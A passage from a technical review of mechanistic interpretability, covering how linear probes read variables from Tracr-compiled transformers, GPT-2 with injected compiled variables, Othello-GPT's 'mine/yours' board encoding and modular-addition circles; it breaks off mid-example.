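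DINOv3's results were intermediate. On pictures of people and animals, the forward R² for their positions was 0.88 and the reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that an accurate linear probe is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. It isn't necessary because a network can pack so many linear variables into overlapping directions that a linear probe can't recover them.

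However, their definition of a linear representation requires the chosen variables to account for most of the variance in the features, and a residual stream holds much more than one program variable. A bracket count could be encoded as a perfect scalar and still have a tiny reverse R². For a single variable, it makes more sense to average the activations at each value first, which cancels the stream's other contents if they are independent of the variable, and then measure the share of variance among those averages that is linear in the value. For the digits, this share is 1 for the scalar encoding, 0.79 for the half circle, 0.32 for the full circle and 0.11 for the categorical encoding. Forward regression gives both the scalar and categorical encodings a perfect score.

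### Encodings, probes and targets

The table collects the derived results. In the last row, the value is the colour *c*, and the network stores *r* and *t*.

| Encoding | Value, by linear regression | Value, by linear classifier | Parity, by one threshold | "Is it 5?", by one threshold | Value, by circular probe of period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |
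| Scalar | Exact | Exact | At most 6 of 10 | No better than always "no" | Returns only 2 or 7 |
| Circular, period 10 | R² of 0.63 | Exact | At most 6 of 10 | Exact | Exact |
| Curved, half circle | R² of 0.98 | Exact | At most 6 of 10 | Exact | Off by up to about 0.5 |
| Relative-frame, balanced data | R² of 0 for *c*, exact for *r* | Chance for *c*, exact for *r* | – | – | – |

Whether a linear probe can read a variable depends on both the encoding and the target function. A linear probe can read the digit from the scalar encoding but not its parity, and it can read *r* from the relative frame but not *c*, although the stored vectors fully determine parity and *c* too. Under the definition that Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a claim that a feature is linearly represented must specify the model, layer, data, target function,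 error measure and tolerance. The half circle, for example, counts as linear only if an R² of 0.98 is within the tolerance.

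## One-hot and scalar variables in compiled transformers

The encodings in a compiled transformer are known in advance because a compiler sets the weights. Tracr, the RASP compiler, uses only categorical and scalar encodings. Its networks therefore show why a computation might need one or the other, and researchers can use them to test probes against known encodings.

### How Tracr assigns an encoding

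Tracr first turns the program into a graph with a node for each operation, then works through the graph to list every value each variable could take. The list is finite because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length, and the operations are deterministic. For example, in a sequence of at most five tokens, the number of x's can only be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Lindner and colleagues note that the list can include values that never occur in practice, so some slots of a one-hot variable may stay at zero on every input.

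Variables are encoded as categorical unless the programmer labels them numerical. Labeling a variable numerical can save a lot of space. For example, a count from 0 to 40 takes 41 dimensions as a categorical variable but only one as a numerical variable.

Tracr also gives each variable its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others. In Tracr's documentation, DeepMind describes them as separate chunks of the vector, so the first variable might take the first five components and the second the next five. Tracr reserves each chunk in every layer, even if the program needs the variable only once.

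Researchers restrict some trained networks to the same two types of variable. In the networks that *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes, a categorical variable can identify a token and a numerical one can store its count.

### Why the operations force the choice

The annotation is less free than it looks, because some operations accept only one encoding. Attention is the strictest. An attention head compares a query vector at the position that receives information with a key vector at each position that might supply it. The score for a pair is **q**ᵀ*W***k**, where *W* is a matrix of weights. If **q** and **k** are both one-hot, the product picks out a single entry of *W*, so the matrix can simply be a table of the relation that the program asks for. For "the key is at most the query", with values from 0 to 2, the table is

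```
            key 0   key 1   key 2
query 0       1       0       0
query 1       1       1       0
query 2       1       1       1
```

Any yes-or-no relation between two variables can go into such a table, and Tracr accepts only categorical variables as keys and queries.

A scalar key would not work here in general, because for a fixed query the score would be a linear function of the key's value. The largest or smallest key would therefore always score highest, and the head could not select the tokens with key 3 when others have keys 1 and 5. For the same reason, a threshold probe cannot isolate a middle value on a line.

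Testing for equality doesn't require one-hot vectors, though. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a different compiler that also uses one-hot vectors, and proves that its networks would work without them. The variables only need orthonormal directions, and each value needs a vector of length 1, because the dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if they are the same. Ten digits on a unit circle meet that condition, so a trained head that matches equal values may be using one-hot vectors, a circle, or ten arbitrary unit vectors.

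Averaging works better with scalar variables than with one-hot ones. When a head averages a scalar over three positions with values 1, 0 and 0, it gets 1/3, which is a valid value in the same dimension. If the same variable were one-hot, with a slot for 0 and a slot for 1, the average would be (2/3, 1/3), which isn't a one-hot vector. Tracr therefore allows a head to move categorical values only if it never attends to more than one token at a time, in which case it just copies the value.

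MLP layers can process both encodings, but they do so differently. With categorical inputs and outputs, the MLP is a lookup table. If it has two inputs, its first layer encodes every pair of values, so two ten-valued variables need 100 pairs. With numerical inputs and outputs, the first layer sorts the input into buckets and the second assigns an output to each bucket. The compiler has already listed the possible inputs, so it can place the buckets around them.

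### A forward pass through `frac_prevs`

The `frac_prevs` program, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x", compiles into a network with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input as a one-hot token, a one-hot position and a constant 1, which the MLP layers use as a bias. Tracr puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the input and gives it its own token dimension. The other two dimensions hold the scalars `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which both start at zero.

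For the input "x a c x", the stream ends up with these contents:

| Contents | x | a | c | x | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token slot that holds a 1 | x | a | c | x | Embedding |
| Position slot that holds a 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Embedding |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Embedding |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | First MLP layer |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Second attention layer |

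The network has four layers because Tracr alternates attention and MLP layers and always starts with attention. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing.

The second attention layer computes `frac_prevs`. At the position of "c", the query is the one-hot vector for position 2. The table for "at most" gives a 1 to positions 0, 1 and 2 and a 0 to position 3. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, which turns them into weights that add up to 1. The first three tokens therefore get a weight of 1/3 each, and the last x gets a weight of almost 0. BOS has a score of 50, so it would receive the weight only if the head had selected no other token. Averaging `is_x` with these weights gives (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. The head writes this value into the `frac_prevs` dimension, where the output layer reads it.

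Positions have to be one-hot in this network because the attention head compares them, and `is_x` has to be a scalar because the head averages it. The two encodings differ only slightly for a yes-or-no variable, since the first MLP layer only copies the token slot for "x" into `is_x`.

A linear probe can read the fraction exactly from this stream, but not the number of x's so far, which is the fraction multiplied by the number of tokens. The stream holds the fraction as a scalar and the number of tokens as a one-hot position, and a linear probe can't multiply them. A researcher who guessed that the program counts x's would therefore get a worse score than one who guessed that it computes the fraction, even though either variable determines the other once the position is known.

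### A count that changes encoding

RASP's `selector_width` operation counts how many positions a selector marks as true in each row. Attention averages, so it can't output a count directly. Tracr uses the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token to work around this.

Suppose a head selects *w* tokens. Tracr raises the score of BOS to equal theirs, so the head spreads its weight evenly over *w* + 1 tokens. The value that it averages is 1 at BOS and 0 everywhere else, so the result is

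```
x = 1 / (1 + w)
```

An MLP layer then computes *w* = 1/*x* − 1.

Lindner and colleagues use this in `sort_unique`, a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, the program counts how many others are smaller, and that count, `target_pos`, is the number's place in the sorted list. For example, if the input is 3, 1, 2, the head at the 3 attends to BOS, 1 and 2 and writes 1/3, which the MLP layer converts to a count of 2. At the 1, the head attends only to BOS and writes 1, for a count of 0. At the 2, it writes 1/2, for a count of 1. A second attention layer then moves each number to its place by matching `target_pos` against positions, so `target_pos` has to be categorical.

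The same count is therefore encoded as a scalar on a reciprocal scale after the attention layer and as a one-hot vector after the MLP layer.

If the counts 0 to 9 are equally common, a linear regression that predicts *w* from the attention layer's output has an R² of only about 0.65, because the points (*w*, 1/(1 + *w*)) lie on a steep curve. After the MLP layer, the R² is 1. A researcher who plots R² by layer might conclude that the MLP layer does the counting, but it only converts a count that the attention layer has already encoded as 1/(1 + *w*). A regression for 1/(1 + *w*) would have an R² of 1 at both layers.

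Without noise, a ten-way linear classifier would also be exact at both layers. But on the reciprocal scale, counts of 0 and 1 are 0.5 apart, while counts of 8 and 9 are about 0.01 apart, so a little noise would make the classifier confuse large counts but not small ones.

### Compression can change the encoding

Tracr's networks use more dimensions than they need, which trained networks probably don't do. To see what happens when dimensions are scarce, Lindner and colleagues placed a learned matrix between the layers and a smaller residual stream. Every layer writes to the stream through this matrix and reads from it through the matrix's transpose. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only the matrix, for 300,000 steps.

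The loss had two equally weighted parts. The first penalised wrong outputs, and the second penalised the squared difference between each layer's output in the compressed network and in the original. Training therefore pushed the compressed network towards keeping the original's intermediate vectors as well as its answers.

The `frac_prevs` network performed just as well when compressed from 14 dimensions to six, but got worse with fewer than six. With eight dimensions, the important variables mostly kept their own directions. The directions for the position slots overlapped, and only one of these slots is active at a time. The directions for `is_x` and the token slot for "x", which contain nearly the same information, also partly overlapped.

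After compression, the `sort_unique` network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original network stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues inspected the layers and traced the difference to `target_pos`, which the original network stores as a one-hot vector and the compressed network stores in a single dimension. They suggest that the compressed network switched to a numerical encoding.

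I'm fairly convinced that the encoding changed, but "numerical" is probably not the whole story. The head that does the sorting uses `target_pos` as its key, and a key that is only a single number can't send a token to the middle of the list. The head must be getting something more from the stream. One candidate is the earlier scalar 1/(1 + *w*), if the compression preserved it. For the token bound for position *i*, the head could use the score

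```
−w − (1 + i)² / (1 + w)
```

which is linear in the two stored numbers and has its maximum at *w* = *i*. The pair (*w*, 1/(1 + *w*)) is a point on a bent curve, and bending is what lets a linear score single out a middle value. The tokens themselves might supply the missing information instead. Lindner and colleagues don't report how the head manages it.

An annotation in Tracr is ground truth for the weights that the compiler wrote. Once training has changed how the network stores its variables, the annotation is only a hypothesis, even if the training was designed to preserve the computation. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for building compression into the compiler. They also say that compressed networks may not stay faithful to the original RASP program, which seems to me slightly too strong for this case. Tracr added the encoding for `target_pos`, which the program never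 specified. The compressed network may well compute the same variable in the same order and store it differently.

The network's accuracy and the accuracy of a linear classifier for `target_pos` can both be near perfect before and after the switch, so neither would have revealed it. Lindner and colleagues found it because they had the original layer outputs to compare against, which nobody has for an ordinary trained network.

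### Putting compiled variables into a language model

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained GPT-2-large, a pretrained language model, to hold the variables of a compiled program. They used three programs: one counts the x's in a string, one adds two numbers, and one solves Shuffle-Dyck, the task of checking whether each type of bracket balances when the types may interleave, as in "[(])".

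They trained GPT-2 together with a linear map from its residual stream to the smaller stream of the compiled network. Three terms of the loss encouraged correct answers, a high cosine similarity between the mapped stream and the compiled stream at each layer, and predictions on ordinary text close to the original model's. At the last of these layers, they also replaced the part of GPT-2's residual stream outside the mapped subspace with the same part from a different example, so that the model couldn't easily solve the task by other means.

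The resulting models had accuracies of 99.9% on Shuffle-Dyck, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. Plain fine-tuning did slightly better on all three. Vergara-Browne and Soto read a variable back by applying the linear map and taking the largest entry among the variable's slots. For the string "[(])", this gives, at each token, the running count of each bracket and the difference between opening and closing brackets.

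Their readout treats every variable as one-hot, including the intermediate scalars 1/(1 + *w*) that arise because the compiled program uses `selector_width`. For the count of opening round brackets, that scalar should fall from 1 to 1/2 when the "(" arrives, but in their printed example, all nine variables of this type decode as "True" at every token. This is presumably because each has only one slot, so picking the largest entry always gives the same result. The information may be in the stream, but a readout designed for one-hot variables can't recover it.

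To test whether the Shuffle-Dyck model uses the variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to its residual stream. Noise in the directions that encode the answer did more damage than the same amount of noise in random directions. This is decent evidence that the model uses the stored answer, though training had more or less forced it to. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the model uses the bracket counts, because the noise was added to the directions for the final result.

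They also tried inputs unlike the training data, including some that the compiled program can't handle.

| Test | Can the compiled program solve it? | Injected model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck, last bracket missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Shuffle-Dyck, three times the length | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Shuffle-Dyck, a new type of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting, only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
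| Counting, y's replaced by z's | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Counting, three times the length | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |

GPT-2's results don't match those of the compiled program, which would do well in the rows marked "Yes" and badly in the others. The counting model failed when z's replaced the y's, a change that makes no difference to the program, and the Shuffle-Dyck model did very well on brackets that its program doesn't cover. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model doesn't seem to represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data. So a linear map can recover a variable very well on familiar inputs and still poorly predict what the model does on other inputs.

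The experiment shows that a pretrained model can encode one-hot variables in a linear subspace when the loss requires it. It doesn't show whether GPT-2 would have learned that encoding on its own, because the loss trained it to make this particular probe succeed.

### Compiled models as tests for probes

A compiled network is a good way to check that a probe works on an encoding it was designed to detect. If a probe for scalars can't find `frac_prevs`, the probe is broken. The same network can show how a mismatched probe fails, as the regression for *w* does on 1/(1 + *w*). Where the program allows either annotation, a researcher could also compile it once with each encoding and check whether a set of probes can distinguish the two networks.

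Many tests on compiled networks don't check how variables are encoded. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score for its method on four Tracr programs. The task was to identify which parts of the attention heads write anything to the residual stream, so the method didn't need to identify any encoding. *InterpBench* (2024) offers 85 networks that are more realistic than compiled ones but trained to follow their circuits. It matches each trained network to its compiled counterpart by attention heads and MLP layers, which specifies where each step happens but not which vectors the trained component uses.

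Some evidence suggests that encodings survive this type of training. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, and used the InterpBench technique to produce 100 variants of each. Networks that shared a program had representations close to linear transformations of one another. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the four programs that sort the list averaged 0.43 among themselves, but 0.01 against the two that count. But the training constrained every variant to follow its compiled original, so the variants may have inherited its encodings. Networks trained from scratch on the same task would be a harder test.

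Compiled networks are also unusually easy to interpret. Tracr aligns its variables with single coordinates, which makes any method that looks at one coordinate at a time seem better than it is. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream where this matters. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation. This especially helps with scalar variables, because their values are stored as magnitudes, which rescaling would change.

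The larger limitation is that people chose the encodings. Tracr makes a variable one-hot because that is the default, or because its attention heads need a table of relations. Neither reason applies to gradient descent, which can arrange a variable's values on a circle, along a bent curve or in many other ways. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that features and algorithms found in Tracr's networks may not generalise to naturally trained ones. Lindner and colleagues give a similar warning about Tracr, their own compiler, and advise treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". They add that some methods may depend on features that only real models have, so a method could fail on a compiled network and still be useful.

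## Othello-GPT: one board, two sets of labels

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In 2022, linear probes for black, white and empty squares did badly on it, but a year later linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" recovered the board from the same network almost perfectly. Othello-GPT learned its encoding in training, whereas people choose the encoding of a compiled network. But the rules of Othello determine the true board after every move, so researchers can still check a probe's output exactly.

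### A network that sees only moves

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's colour. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can change squares on the far side of the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations*. It is a transformer with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Each token names one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, so a game is a list of squares, with no mention of colours or rules. Most later work uses the version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this,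 because a copy trained without the games that open at C5, about a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

A program for this task would naturally have a variable for each square, with three possible values.

### Probing for black and white

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probes had an accuracy of 79.6%, and the best MLP probes 98.3%. On a network with random weights, linear probes reached 71 to 73% and MLP probes about 74%. Always answering "empty" would have been right about 53% of the time. Since the linear probes did only slightly better than those on the random network, Li and colleagues called the representation "nonlinear in an essential way".

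The linear probes probably decoded which squares held discs and very little about the discs' colours. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and on half of the remaining 47%. Its accuracy would be 76.5%, which is close to what the linear probes achieved. Empty squares are easy to identify because, outside the centre, a square is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared, which Li and colleagues note is a linear function of the moves. The overall accuracy hid the probes' poor performance on colour by averaging it with their performance on occupancy, which is easier to decode.

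An MLP probe might compute the colours itself from simpler information, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations. For a chosen square, they used gradient descent to change the activations at the last position until the MLP probe's output for that square was a different colour, then repeated this at each later layer. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edits and 0.12 with them. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edits cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This was strong evidence that the network used the information the probe decoded.

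### How the relative frame came to light

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes about 20 hours of work by Nanda on the published weights. He suspected that the network stored some simpler variables linearly and that the MLP probes were computing the colours from them. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted the same thing, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, expected a truly nonlinear representation.

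Nanda found the answer in individual neurons, some of which fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the reverse on even-numbered ones. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the current player's own. The neuron's weights also favoured positions where the next square on that diagonal, beyond D1, was empty. That arrangement makes a move to the empty square legal.

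Nanda then trained one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Both had near-perfect accuracy, and their directions were almost exactly opposite. Each probe also worked reasonably well on the other's positions when he flipped its output. This reversal between turns is the exclusive-or problem from the relative-frame derivation. Nanda speculates that the 2022 MLP probes extracted whose turn it was and whether each disc belonged to that player, then combined the two.

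### The same network with new labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested this more systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They relabelled every disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" otherwise, and trained a linear probe on all positions together. Each row of the table gives the accuracies, in per cent, at a successive point in the residual stream.

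| Point in the stream | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, colour labels | MLP probe, colour labels | Linear probe, relative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
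| 7 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

A further baseline, guessing each square's most common colour at each move, was right 61.8% of the time. Linear probes for colour stay near 75% accuracy at every layer, while linear probes for relative labels reach about 99.5%.

The untrained network is a strangely weak baseline, since always answering "empty" would score much higher. The 71 to 73% from 2022 is a safer comparison. The last column also seems to start one layer later than the two before it. Its first entry is 90.9%, and row 0 should be the embedding, which holds only the latest move and its position. But elsewhere in the paper, a probe on the embedding distinguishes empty from occupied squares only 76.8% of the time, so a probe there could hardly reach 90.9% on three classes. Even after shifting the last column by one layer, the linear probe with relative labels beats the MLP probe with colour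 labels at every layer.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) supports this reading with a replication on a separately trained eight-layer model. With relative labels, linear probes were 90.8% accurate after the first layer and 99.5% accurate after the last. With colour labels, accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 75.8% across the layers.

### Editing squares with a single vector

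Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also changed squares without gradient-based edits, by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Gradient method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two methods perform almost identically on flips because, when black is to move, changing a disc from black to white is the same edit as changing it from mine to yours. A successful edit through a colour probe therefore couldn't show which frame the network used. Adding a fixed direction is more informative because the same "yours" vector has to turn a disc white when black is to move and black when white is to move. It does this with very few errors.

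*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second copy of the board by training linear probes on layer 5, removing the directions they used for each square, and training new linear probes on the remaining activations. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which the paper presents as confirmation that the representation is unique. This is good evidence against a second linear copy, but linear probes could miss a nonlinear one. The 33% is also hard to interpret, since always guessing "empty" would score higher unless the test weighted the three labels equally.

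The network doesn't always seem to need the full board to predict legal moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from around move 30, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where their probes first read all 64 squares correctly, possibly because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the board representation after move 30 still cut the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The researchers suggest that several circuits contribute to the prediction and that only some of them use the board representation.

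### Why legal moves favour "mine" and "yours"

In Othello, the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. A single neuron can therefore detect a pattern for both players if the labels are relative. It adds up the evidence that one square is empty, another is "theirs" and a third is "mine", and fires if the total passes a threshold. Detecting the same pattern with colour labels would take two neurons, and each would also need an input for whose turn it is.

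The relative frame is also easy to compute from the input. Tokens don't include who made each move, but turns alternate, so two moves are by the same player if their positions are an even distance apart. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found some attention heads that attend only to "my" moves and others only to "your" moves. These heads switch between odd-numbered and even-numbered moves at each new position. In RASP terms, such a head uses a selector that is true when two positions are an even distance apart, or an odd distance apart, so it can collect one player's moves without a variable for which player is black. In the model that Hazineh and colleagues trained, nearly all the heads in layers 3 and 4 were of these two types, compared with about a quarter in layer 8.

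Knowing who placed a disc on a square tells you that the square is occupied, but not the disc's current color, because later moves can flip it. The network computes whether a square is empty almost immediately. The probe that distinguished empty from occupied squares was 76.8% accurate at the embedding and 98.9% accurate just after the first attention layer. For a played move, the first-layer heads write a vector that points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86.

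Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found a variable, FLIPPED, that a simple program for legal moves might not include. It records whether the latest move flipped the disc on a given square. Linear probes for it had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 75 at the first point they tested and 97 at the best one. Subtracting the FLIPPED direction for a disc that had just changed colour reduced average errors from 1.686 to 0.486, a clear effect, though weaker than those of the board directions.

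FLIPPED is a surprising variable to find in a transformer. A program that updated the board one move at a time would need to compute flips, but eight layers can't carry out up to 60 updates in sequence. The relative labels may help explain why the model represents it. An untouched disc switches between mine and yours every turn. A disc that the latest move flipped keeps its relative label, because its colour and the player to move have both changed. FLIPPED therefore marks the discs whose relative labels stay the same from one position to the next.

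### What the two sets of probes could show

The linear colour probes failed because of their labels. The residual stream held the board in a form that linear probes could read, but the researchers had trained the probes to predict a different function of the board. The mistake in 2022 was to conclude from this failure that the board is not stored linearly, which assumes that colour is the variable the network stores.

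The MLP probes showed that the colours were recoverable, and the edits showed that the network used the information behind them. But an MLP probe could have succeeded just as well if the network had stored absolute colours nonlinearly, so its accuracy couldn't show which set of labels matched the network's representation. The more powerful probe worked despite the problem with the labels, so it didn't reveal the problem. Two easy checks could have exposed it: scoring occupied squares separately from empty ones, and training separate probes for black's and white's turns.

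Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg say that their results "do not contradict" those of 2022. This is fair in that colour is a nonlinear function of what the network stores linearly. They also suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. For example, a neuron that stores the square of a distance represents the distance nonlinearly but its square linearly. This suggestion seems too cautious for Othello-GPT, because its neurons and attention heads alternate with the player to move regardless of which labels a researcher prefers. That alternation is evidence for the relative frame, and it doesn't depend on the probes.

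### Smaller models and other architectures

A network doesn't always use the board that a probe can read from it. Hazineh and colleagues trained models with as little as one layer and one attention head, and even the smallest predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the relative board from one-layer models about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones. But editing that board changed the predictions as expected only in a model with four layers and one head, not in the one-layer models.

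The result for one-layer models may be partly due to their architecture. If the edit comes after the only layer, only the linear output map can act on it. Legality depends on combinations of squares, which a linear map can't compute from an edited board. The same explanation could apply to the eight-layer model, where edits to the last two layers had no visible effect even though probe accuracy was near its peak. Edits worked best in the middle layers.

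In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello, including T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of synthetic games, all seven had error rates below 0.1%. They then aligned the final-layer activations of pairs of models with a linear map and found cosine similarities between 69% and 97%. They see this as stronger evidence for a shared world model than the earlier probes provided.

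However, the alignments provide little evidence about how the models encode the board. Yuan and Søgaard didn't compare colour labels with relative ones, and similarity between two models doesn't show which variables they share. They also used models trained on only 20,000 games for this comparison. When those games were synthetic, the models' top predictions were illegal 24 to 38% of the time, so many of the similarities are between models that had not yet learned the game well.

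### Changing the rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, varied the game. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. A third variant keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked for every game, including in networks that had learned two games at once.

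In these mixed networks, the games largely shared one encoding. Chawla and colleagues could edit the board of one variant with a probe trained on ordinary Othello almost as well as with the variant's own probe. For the scrambled game, the probe directions looked unrelated to those for ordinary Othello when compared directly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. After the best-fitting rotation, the similarity was 0.98, versus 0.68 for random probes.

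All the variants described here treat the two players alike, so none of them tests whether this symmetry explains the relative frame. A game with different rules for black and white would be a better test. If symmetry is the reason for the frame, absolute colours should be more useful to a network trained on such a game.

MetaOthello also gives an example of a probe that fails because the variable is mostly missing. Some move sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and DelFlank but lead to different boards. Beyond about 12 moves, such sequences almost never come from a random DelFlank game, so the network predicts best by treating them as ordinary Othello. On these sequences, layer-5 probes for the ordinary board were about 99% accurate, while those for the DelFlank board fell to about 67%, despite being accurate on random DelFlank games. When Chawla and colleagues added a vector at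 layer 2 that pushed the network towards DelFlank, the accuracy of the DelFlank probes rose to 77.4%. Because the same probes worked on other inputs and partly recovered here, how the board is encoded is unlikely to be the main problem.

### Structure shared among the directions

The relative labels give 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Ordinary linear probes treat these directions as unrelated, but early plots hinted that they follow the layout of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) projected the 2023 probe directions onto two dimensions and found a grid in which neighbouring squares had neighbouring directions. Li and colleagues had drawn similar plots in 2022. Even the probes for their random network produced a jumbled version of the grid, so the pattern doesn't come entirely from what the network learned.

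Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the directions are built from shared parts. A tensor product representation is a way to bind two vectors together, here one for a square and one for its state, by multiplying every coordinate of the first by every coordinate of the second. Their probe learns a vector **r** for each square, a vector **f** for each state, and a linear map *M* that turns the residual stream *h* into a matrix *B*:

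```
B = M(h)
score(square s, state c) = r_sᵀ B f_c
```

The score is still linear in *h*, so this is a linear probe whose 192 directions are built from shared components. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for states, it was 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probes. The main axis of the state vectors separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates mine from yours.

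Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also trained this type of probe on artificial activations, in which every combination of square and state had its own random vector. The probe reached 99% on these too, although the squares shared no components. Its 99% on the real network therefore isn't evidence that the network shares components between squares.

The reduction in parameters also overstates the compression. The ordinary probes need at most 128 dimensions, because adding the same vector to all three directions for a square doesn't change any prediction. The tensor-product probe can use up to 104. When Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg compressed the ordinary probes to the same number of parameters by a standard method, accuracy fell to 85%. But that version had only 80 dimensions, so the gap in accuracy isn't due to structure alone.

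The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in the learned space are also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explain 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the artificial activations and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly assigned colours. The statistics of real boards therefore produce some of the pattern, but it is considerably stronger in the network's activations.

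Edits based on the tensor-product probe and edits based on the ordinary directions both brought errors close to zero, so the interventions don't favour either description. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg don't claim that the network uses separate square and state vectors. A candidate program could represent the board as 64 separate variables or as a single table indexed by square, and the probe accuracies and edits so far are compatible with both.

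## Encodings in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

Researchers have trained many transformers smaller than Othello-GPT on tasks that a person can program correctly in a few lines, such as modular addition, copying, sorting and bracket matching. Training alone determines how these networks store the intermediate variables, and they often use neither of Tracr's two encodings.

### Modular addition on circles

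Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 is 1 when the modulus is 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network first memorised these pairs, and its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

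Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embeddings, which splits their variation across the numbers 0 to 112 into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits on a circle at the angle 2π*ka*/113, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle *k* times. The five circles take up ten of the residual stream's 128 dimensions. Training produced this encoding even though there was room for a one-hot encoding, which would have used 113.

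To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/113, the identities are

```
cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
```

The attention and MLP layers compute these products approximately. The output layer then scores each candidate answer *c* as cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is linear in the two results and highest when *c* is the sum.

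Here is 3 + 7 with a modulus of 8 and one circle, on which each step is 45°:

```
3 → 135° → (−0.71,  0.71)
7 → 315° → ( 0.71, −0.71)

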